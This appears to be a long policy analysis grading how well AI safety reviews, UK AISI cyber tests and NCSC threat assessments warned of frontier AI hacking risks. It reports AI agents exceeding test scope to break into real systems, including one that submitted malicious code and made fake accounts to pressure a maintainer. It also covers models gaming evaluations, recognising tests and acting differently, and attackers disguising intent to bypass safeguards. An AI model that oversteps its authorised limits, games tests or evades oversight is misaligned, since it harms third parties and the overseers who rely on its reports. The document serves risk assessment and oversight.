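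Still, the statement is less reassuring than it sounds, since hardly anything short of a catastrophe could prove it wrong. The evidence for it has also changed since February, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that the worrying behaviours had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratories, and that models showing them typically failed in basic ways or got caught. By the summer, agents had cooperated unnoticed for weeks, and the Australian government had been unaware of a breach for twelve weeks. OpenAI's records suggest that some of the agents recognised they were exceeding the test's scope and carried on, which bears on the second of the three conditions, the tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

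Bengio's own language also changed. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, he said that "uncontrolled AI agents" had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. Most people would call that a loss of control, but it doesn't meet the definition in the report he chairs. A scale with some levels between "unreliable" and "out of anyone's control" would have let the writers classify these cases.

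In the edition's best warning, Bengio and colleagues said that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". They also described reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the intended job. Stealing the answers to a test is a clear example. On the grading scale for warnings, this counts as a described mechanism, with a lead time of four and a half months before the Medicare breach and about five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta found their own cases only when they went looking, which further supports the warning.

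The warning was only partly right. The writers expected tests to miss a danger that would then cause harm after release. In the Hugging Face case, the harm occurred during the test, and one of the models involved had not been released. A regulator who responded to the warning by tightening checks on new releases would not have prevented it.

The interim report's conclusion that no existing method can prove a system safe is the oldest claim in the series and has held up best. It is still true more than two years later. However, it has little value as a warning because it included no date or mechanism and would have been just as true if nothing had gone wrong.

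### The UN panel's first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works faster and covers more topics. Its 40 members, all of them authors, published on 1 July 2026, within five months of their appointment, and included benchmark results up to that spring. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. They promise balance, which they define as evaluating data without undue optimism or pessimism. Besides risks, they assess benefits, the economy, human rights, culture and the gap between rich and poor countries, so hazards from frontier models get only part of a fairly short document.

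The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. This warning came 13 days after an OpenAI model entered the Medicare portal, but twelve weeks before that event was publicly disclosed and days before the attack on Hugging Face. The panel can take some credit for that. However, the evidence it cites for the most serious behaviour, such as models breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down, comes from laboratories, and nothing in its summary would have led an official to expect an agent in a government system that month.

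In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. The panel could describe that jump only in July, so its lead time from the first demonstration is about minus three months, a delay that is usual for a literature review. The panel usefully added that developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, while no outsider sets or verifies those thresholds, but this was a problem governments already had.

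The panel may yet do better with its thematic briefs, which it intends to issue through the year to cover "developments as they arise". The 2027 report, which the United Nations describes as the panel's first comprehensive one, is due in May. If the panel waited until then to cover the summer's break-ins, its account would come eleven months after the Medicare breach. A brief could appear within weeks if the panel's 40 members can agree on it that quickly.

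### The case for consensus reviews and the case against

The main argument for these reviews is that most governments have no better source of information. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Officials in those countries have no testing institute or classified briefings to rely on, so a review that is six months out of date may still be their earliest warning.

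Agreement among rivals also makes a finding harder to dismiss. The UN panel has members from the United States, China and Russia. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that the UN report's authors come from all five of the UN's regional groups. This advantage is fragile. The United States had a nominee on the 2025 safety report's advisory panel but is missing from the list of countries in the 2026 edition.

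Careful reviewing probably also prevents false alarms, which are harmful themselves. Experiments have found that AI-written text can change people's beliefs about as well as human writing, a result that could easily have led to a headline about mass manipulation. Bengio and colleagues instead reported little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory, and noted that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated.

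The first argument against relying on expert reviews is that the method has a built-in delay. Willison lists three documents that explain the Hugging Face attack, including a paper of 11 May 2026 that introduced ExploitGym, a set of tests of whether agents can turn software flaws into real attacks. The paper came out five months after the safety report's cut-off and two months before the attack, so reviewers could have used it in time only if they were working in the weeks between its publication and the attack.

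The other problem, which a faster schedule would not solve, is that much of the important evidence is published too late or not at all. In May and June 2026, the most important facts were in OpenAI's logs, and for part of that time OpenAI itself had not noticed them. Reviewers who rely on published research see even less than government experts, who at least receive the test data that developers choose to share.

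Consensus is more likely to water down the wording of the UN panel than that of the safety report, whose writers can overrule their reviewers. The panel's July text was more measured than Bengio's September speech, in which he told the Security Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat", but the comparison isn't quite fair because the break-ins became public between the two. If anything, the safety report's worst sentence was too confident, and the nominees of 30 governments, a group of senior scientists and reviewers from five of the leading AI companies either let it through or failed to get it changed.

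The case against relying on expert reviews for early detection is stronger than the case for it. Literature reviews are good at explaining how something could go wrong but bad at predicting when, and in February 2026 the safety report was right about how and wrong about when. Better wording could fix part of this problem. Bengio and colleagues had enough evidence to write that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack by December 2025, that the length of tasks agents could handle was doubling every seven months, and that the first such attack could therefore come before the next edition.

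## Governments' own tests of AI models

Governments that test AI models themselves can sometimes find a new capability before the model goes on sale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and in April 2026 it reported that one of them could take over a small simulated company network unaided. About ten weeks earlier, the International AI Safety Report had said that AI could not yet carry out attacks autonomously. About two months after AISI's report, an OpenAI model entered the Australian Medicare portal. Testing can therefore produce a warning before the first harm, but the public benefits only if officials publish the results in time.

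### How the institute tests a model

In February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing models before their release. Developers let its staff query a model, sometimes with weaker safeguards than ordinary users will face. AISI also tests models that are already public, including open-weight ones.

The quickest tests are question sets that a computer marks. The biology and chemistry sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Long tasks are more demanding. In one, a model writes full instructions for a laboratory experiment, and other models grade them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the instructions lack something essential. To check the grades, the institute tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

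The simplest tests of hacking ability are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these puzzles are less complex than real networks and rarely include anyone watching for intruders. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

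Trials with human participants come closest to measuring real danger. Researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. These trials are probably also the slowest tests, because they need volunteers and laboratory time. Staff can give a question set to every new model on the day it arrives, but a better model may be out before a trial ends.

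### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute first published its trends in December 2025, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had tested more than 30 systems, usually repeating each task ten times per model. The charts show the best result achieved by each date, and the main indicators had all risen.

| Area | Indicator | Earlier result | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Apprentice-level tasks completed | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
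| Cyber | Expert-level tasks completed | None before 2025 | First success in 2025 |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to PhD holders | 40% lower in 2022 | 60% higher in 2025 |
| Biology and chemistry | Score on laboratory troubleshooting, relative to experts | First higher in mid-2024 | Almost 90% higher in 2025 |
| Autonomy | Software tasks of an hour or more completed | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
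| Autonomy | Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to get past them | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology results are the most worrying, because the institute also tested what people could do with the models. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. In separate studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more did better. The link between heavier use and better results is weaker evidence, since keen or able participants may have used the model more.

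The safeguards row is more encouraging than the full evidence because it compares only two models, on requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. The institute's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to misuse, as differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

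Some of the studies made a hazard look smaller. Almost a third of chatbot users in a British survey had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election. But when the institute compared AI with ordinary internet search in an experiment, both improved people's political knowledge by nearly the same amount. A literature review could not have filled this gap, because it can only report experiments that others have already run.

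The institute's statement that frontier models "still struggle to complete realistic, step-by-step cyber challenges" became outdated within four months. The institute based it on tests in a nine-stage cyber range, where models increasingly passed the first stage but seldom the second or third. The statement was probably true when written, but the institute didn't estimate how long it would remain true. It told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, although the report included a growth rate they could have used to make one.

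The institute's staff have since published individual results as blog posts instead of producing a second edition. This suits a fast-moving hazard better than a yearly report does. But while cyber results have appeared every month or two since the spring, the biology and chemistry scores from December 2025 seem to be the latest in public. Early warning matters most for hazards like engineered pathogens, so it is odd that their public indicators are the oldest. The institute withholds details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, but it could update the headline scores without revealing those details.

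### What officials knew before the public

The institute shared most of its findings privately before December 2025. It did publish a snapshot of test results in May 2024 and two joint reports with its American counterpart later that year, but outsiders had to wait up to two years for its assessment of how fast models were improving.

The trends report shortened the delay between findings and publication but did not eliminate it. In February 2026 the institute's staff calculated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling almost twice as fast as previously published. They published the new estimate three months later, on 13 May. They also found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking, based on models released between January and September 2025. AISI published that result only in July 2026, when it reported that the gap had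 since narrowed.

Some secrecy is justified because developers share unreleased models in confidence, and a detailed account of a dangerous test could help a criminal. But publishing the doubling time in February would have done little harm, since it would not identify any company or help anyone hack.

### The length of cyber tasks

This indicator is the best case for judging the institute's revisions because the institute has published several figures for it and explained how it gets them. Staff estimate how long each hacking task would take a human expert. They timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. They then record how often each model succeeds, work out the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time (its time horizon), and fit an exponential curve through the best models' time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI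 cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes as an example.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 8 months, as an upper bound | December 2025 |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 13 May 2026 |
| AISI, May 2026 | Newest two models | Above both trends, no new figure | 13 May 2026 |

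With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold under the earlier estimate. Part of the difference arises because the newer estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps. Leaving out any single model would change the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

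Outside researchers found similar rates. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI models' time horizons on software tasks, imply that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The safety research firm Lyptus Research put the doubling time for hacking at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Since these groups used different tasks, the acceleration is unlikely to be a quirk of the institute's tests.

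In May 2026, AISI reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded" both trends. It could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were no longer hard enough, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more (the longest would take 12), and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

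To keep results comparable, the institute allows each model only 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that staff can't calculate a time horizon. But the limit also makes models look weaker than they are. A later AISI study found that raising test budgets changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve, as well as how capable each model looks.

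### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the developer of Mythos Preview, gave an early warning when it announced the model's restricted release on 7 April 2026. It wanted the selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools, and it committed more than $100 million to the effort.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and published its findings within two weeks of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take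 a human professional about 20 hours.

The conditions were easy in some ways, because the model started with access to a weakly defended network and nobody was monitoring it or fighting back. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems once it was inside. This warning is well worded because it states both the capability and its limits.

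The trend gave very little notice of the size of the jump. An official who relied on the public doubling time would have expected the time horizon to grow by a little over half between November and April, while the unpublished estimate implied that it would double. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or nearly two years even at the faster rate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5.

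That calculation probably exaggerates the surprise, since it starts from one model that may have been below the trend and treats success on six long tasks as a time horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed all the public evidence in June, estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. It was less sure of the practical gain in finding flaws. Sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating, noting that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The similar test results show that Anthropic's lead was short, but a few quiet weeks after a launch are weak evidence that the capability is harmless, because attackers could still use it later.

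Results from the range gave a better hint. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, had completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. Counting only completed runs would have shown no progress until April, but the step count showed that an earlier model was already completing half the steps on average.

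By May the institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement on The Last Ones from 3 successes to 6 could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%) overlap widely. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. It also shows that a single test before release isn't enough, because a developer can improve a model without giving it a new name.

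### Zero Energy

Models had solved both ranges, so the institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

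| Range | Model | Runs solved | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | By early May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 13 May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 13 May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1 December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 1 December 2026 |
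| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 1 December 2026 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time and cost of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models have perfect scores, but time and cost can still show how quickly attacks are becoming faster and cheaper on a range that every new model solves.

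The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders seems the most important limitation. Irregular, an outside testing firm, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%. In February 2025, Ghanem had described plans to include defensive tools in the institute's ranges, but nearly two years later the hardest range still had no active defenders.

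Switching off the safeguards is easier to defend. OpenAI had also reduced them in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so models without full safeguards have already caused harm. Criminals can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. For early warning, it makes sense to prioritize measuring what a model can do over how well its developer restrains it.

Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The institute's result doesn't strictly contradict this, because Irregular and the institute may define "hardened" differently and the head start may have mattered. Still, a company reassured by Irregular's finding would have had reason to reconsider in December, since a model's failure in one test is weak evidence that it would fail elsewhere.

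The time-horizon trend could not have provided early warning of these results, because the tasks behind it were too easy by May. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". His staff knew in the spring that models were improving faster than either published trend, and they were already building harder tests. But at the February rate, the time horizon doubles about every five months, so a range that is difficult when its designers start work may be easy by the time they finish.

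The developer again warned the public first. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its own safety framework. It confirmed that rating when it unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. The institute's range results came three months later. They gave useful independent support for OpenAI's judgement, especially for readers who suspect companies of exaggerating the power of their products, but they came too late to be the first alert.

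Attackers without access to the best closed models get similar tools later. In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, models as capable as Mythos Preview should have become freely available between August and November 2026. British officials dated an increase in AI-assisted attacks to September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). If AISI publishes a result promptly, defenders therefore have several months to prepare for less well-funded attackers, but a three-month delay in publishing could use up most of that time.

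### American evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly with Britain's AISI. AISI lists two joint evaluations from that year, both of models the testers received before release. The public got the results after release.

| Model | Released or announced | Government results published | Delay |
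| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (UK only) | 7 April 2026 | By 20 April 2026 | Under 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (UK only) | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 2 weeks |

Customers could use three of these four models before they could read a government's findings. A two-week delay is short compared with the schedule of any expert review, but it means that "pre-deployment testing" protects the public only if officials use the results privately, for example to persuade a company to strengthen its safeguards.

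In July 2026 the American and British governments published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Defenders can use such comparisons to estimate how long they have before a capability spreads, but American officials have a political interest in showing that American companies are ahead. Britain's part in the testing makes the result somewhat easier to trust.

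### The test that reached real people

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs of two hacking challenges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

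The attempted attacks failed. The institute reported that, as far as its staff know, "no real-world harm resulted" (technical account quoted in Willison, *Incident Report*, 2026). Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that they also hadn't told the agents what was forbidden online. The lack of instructions may explain some of the behaviour, though few people would need to be told not to attack a stranger's project.

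The institute had identified the hazard in advance but did not change its own procedures in time. In March it published a set of tests of whether agents could break out of closed environments. On 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and on the same day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Four days later, the institute began its own test with open internet access. The agents' conduct was more severe than its staff had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

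AISI responded much faster than the companies had. On 28 July, its staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems. They stopped the tests and made the incident public by 5 August, whereas the public waited 14 weeks to hear of the Medicare breach. AISI's *Incident Report* explains why it tests under such permissive conditions, and a technical report gives the details.

The institute then developed a new indicator from the incident. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. It published this result two months after the incident and less than four weeks after OpenAI unveiled the model. A literature review could not have produced a repeatable measurement from a surprising event so quickly.

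### Access and evaluation awareness

A result like that is possible only while companies cooperate. The institute gets its access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, as the Australian newspaper Shepparton News noted in its account of the July incident. A developer with something to hide could therefore decline. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to demand access as one of the gaps in the country's rules.

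The institute also often lacks the access needed to retrain a model and see what a determined attacker could make it do. It doesn't always have time to build the best tools for the model, either. In one experiment, two weeks of work on an agent's instructions and tools raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Attackers can spend longer than that, so published scores may understate the danger.

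Scores are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. For the trends report, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the test and behaved differently. AISI acknowledges that the search would have missed a model that hid its intentions. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside a closed test environment had identified the organisation testing it.

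The problem also affects apparently good results. When the institute replayed the scenario from July, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at recognising a test, and the attack rate alone can't show which. Cheating can instead make a model look more capable than it is. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

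Tests shortly before release may also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". One of the models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was not yet on sale. To catch such a case, government testers would need access to a model while the company is still training it and using it internally.

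## Threat assessments by security agencies

Security agencies gather secret intelligence and investigate attacks, so they are well placed to find out whether hostile governments or criminal gangs are using AI in real attacks, which laboratory tests can't show. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that fully automated advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027, one of the most testable forecasts in any recurring risk report. Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as an attack.

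### How intelligence assessments differ from scientific reviews

Readers of a scientific review can check its claims against the published studies it cites. The NCSC relies partly on classified intelligence and doesn't show the public which source supports which judgement. It gives readers a judgement, a word for how probable it is and the period it covers.

Secret sources can reveal what an adversary intends to do. The week before Russian forces entered Ukraine, Defence Intelligence, part of the British Ministry of Defence, tweeted President Putin's invasion plan, which reviewers of published research could not have discovered.

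Agencies define their probability words because readers, and even analysts, misunderstand them. In March 1951, American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". According to the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the people who had agreed on that phrase had meant odds ranging from 20% to 80%. British analysts now use the seven probability bands in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the country's intelligence analysts.

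| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

If the analysts are well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they call "unlikely" will happen. PHIA also tells analysts to avoid sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making it clear. A judgement that follows these rules counts as a dated probability on the grading scale for warnings, which is more than most scientific reviews offer.

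Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. Neither of the NCSC's first two AI assessments includes such a rating. A reader therefore can't tell whether an "unlikely" is based on good intelligence or an educated guess.

### What changed between the NCSC's first two assessments

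Most of the second assessment's judgements have a counterpart in the NCSC's first.

| Subject | January 2024 (to 2025) | May 2025 (to 2027) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount and impact of attacks | Almost certain to increase | Almost certain to increase | Kept |
| Kinds of attack | Improved versions of existing techniques | Highly likely to be improved versions of existing techniques | Kept, with a probability added |
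| Finding and exploiting software flaws | AI likely to help, but human expertise still needed | Highly likely to be the most significant development | Strengthened |
| Time left to install security fixes | Already shrinking, highly likely to get harder | Down to days, almost certain to shrink further | Strengthened |
| Advanced uses of AI | Unlikely before 2025 | Only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in the near term | Kept, without a firm date |
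| Phishing and other deception | The main benefit to attackers | One current use among several | Weakened |
| Ransomware | AI likely to add to the threat | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Help for each type of attacker | Graded in a table | No table | Dropped |
| Attacks on AI systems themselves | Out of scope | Almost certain to give attackers more ways in | Added |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | Not mentioned | Unlikely to 2027 | Added |
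| Breakthroughs in AI | Assumed not to happen | "Technical surprise is likely" | Reversed |

The judgement about software flaws was the agency's best. Eleven months after the second assessment, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in this ability. Officials who took the assessment seriously had most of a year to get security fixes installed faster.

The judgement about existing techniques predates both assessments. Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm, reports that the agency already expected in its 2023 annual review that AI would amplify existing threats before it created new ones. By the time of the NCSC's next annual review (2024), criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, so part of the forecast had come true. The forecast has held up well, but the later assessment deserves no extra credit for repeating it.

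The agency was sensible to drop the assumption about breakthroughs, but the sentence that replaced it makes the assessment harder to fault, because almost any error can count as a technical surprise. Unfortunately, the agency also dropped the table in which it had graded how much AI would help three types of attacker with five tasks. That table had predicted minimal or no help with lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). An updated version would have let readers quickly see which grades the analysts had changed.

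In standards published six weeks before the second assessment, PHIA (2025) asked analysts to state how their key judgements differ from earlier published ones. The NCSC wrote only that the second assessment "builds on" the first, so readers have to compare the two line by line to find out what changed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, four months after the second assessment, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a few successful intrusions. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of the work.

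AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, from searching for flaws to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Stealing a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

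These figures measure labour and provide little evidence about who controls an attack, because an operator who spends ten minutes on it may still make all the important decisions.

The campaign was close to what the NCSC had predicted. It expected skilled attackers to automate parts of an attack but stay involved themselves, which it called "human-machine teaming". Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

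All of this evidence comes from one company, which estimated the AI's share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Outsiders can't check the estimate. *State of Security* (2026), by the security firm Recorded Future, concludes, however, that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations" and that most use of AI in malware was at an early stage.

Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic described its most striking case and Recorded Future described the general picture. The spies also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools and wrote little malware, so a survey of malware would probably have missed what was new about them. The striking case is more useful for early warning because a new hazard is rare at first.

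### How attackers used AI in 2026

By the following summer, many more attackers were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. A Russian espionage group used agents to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

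People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. None of the published cases is a deliberate attack that ran from start to finish without anyone in charge.

The NCSC's forecast of who would benefit from AI has held up less well than its forecast about automation. It expected novices to gain mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption, and only well-resourced states to use AI's full potential in the near term. But Anthropic found individual criminals and a politically motivated hacker running campaigns against many victims at once, which a year earlier would have required several skilled people. The agency could still defend its forecast because "full potential" is vague.

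Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for how well they coordinate AI agents rather than for technical skill. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to help with lateral movement, while the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. This fall supports the NCSC's decision to give deception less prominence in its second assessment.

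The figure for lateral movement is probably too low for the most capable attackers. Mishcon de Reya points out that they may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

The attackers in the September cyber cases all used weaker models than Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models at hacking by only several months, so attackers will probably soon have better tools that no company monitors.

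### Was full automation "unlikely"?

In May 2025 the NCSC rated the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as "unlikely to 2027". It added that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

| What counts as an attack | Nearest case | Did people direct it? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A capability shown in a test | OpenAI models took over the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, reported December 2026 | No, but the models had a head start and faced no active defenders | Happened, or very nearly |
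| An accidental intrusion by a company's own agents | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Happened, if the attack was advanced enough |
| A deliberate attack by an adversary | Operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026 | Yes, they chose targets and reviewed stolen data | No public case |

Deliberate attacks are the fairest test of the judgement, because the rest of the assessment is about what hostile states and criminals will do, and the added sentence concerns "cyber actors". By that test, the judgement has held for 19 months. The wording is ambiguous, though, because "the development of" attacks suggests that a working capability is enough, even if nobody uses it against a victim.

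It isn't clear when the forecast period ends. "To 2027" could mean the end of 2026, which is less than a month away, or the end of 2027. Under PHIA's standards, a judgement should include a timeframe so that others can test it. A year's ambiguity is large when the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in less than five months.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how much depends on the reading. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Taking "unlikely" as 30%:

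- if no such attack occurs, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- if one occurs, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The NCSC's forecast scores much better than that if only deliberate attacks count, and much worse if tests and accidents also count. In either case, one forecast can't show whether the agency's analysts are well calibrated.

The added sentence, that skilled people would stay in the loop, is harder to defend because it has no probability word. It rules out an outcome that the analysts had just given about a 30% chance. A hospital security manager who remembered only that sentence would have been more reassured than the analysts intended. The September cases also raise doubts about how skilled those people need to be.

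Under either reading, the forecast would not have prepared anyone for the summer's accidental break-ins. Security agencies sort threats by adversary, and the NCSC's 2024 table had a row listing the intent of each type of attacker. The AI agents that entered the Australian Medicare portal were not acting for a hostile government or a criminal, so they don't fit that scheme.

### AI in American and European assessments

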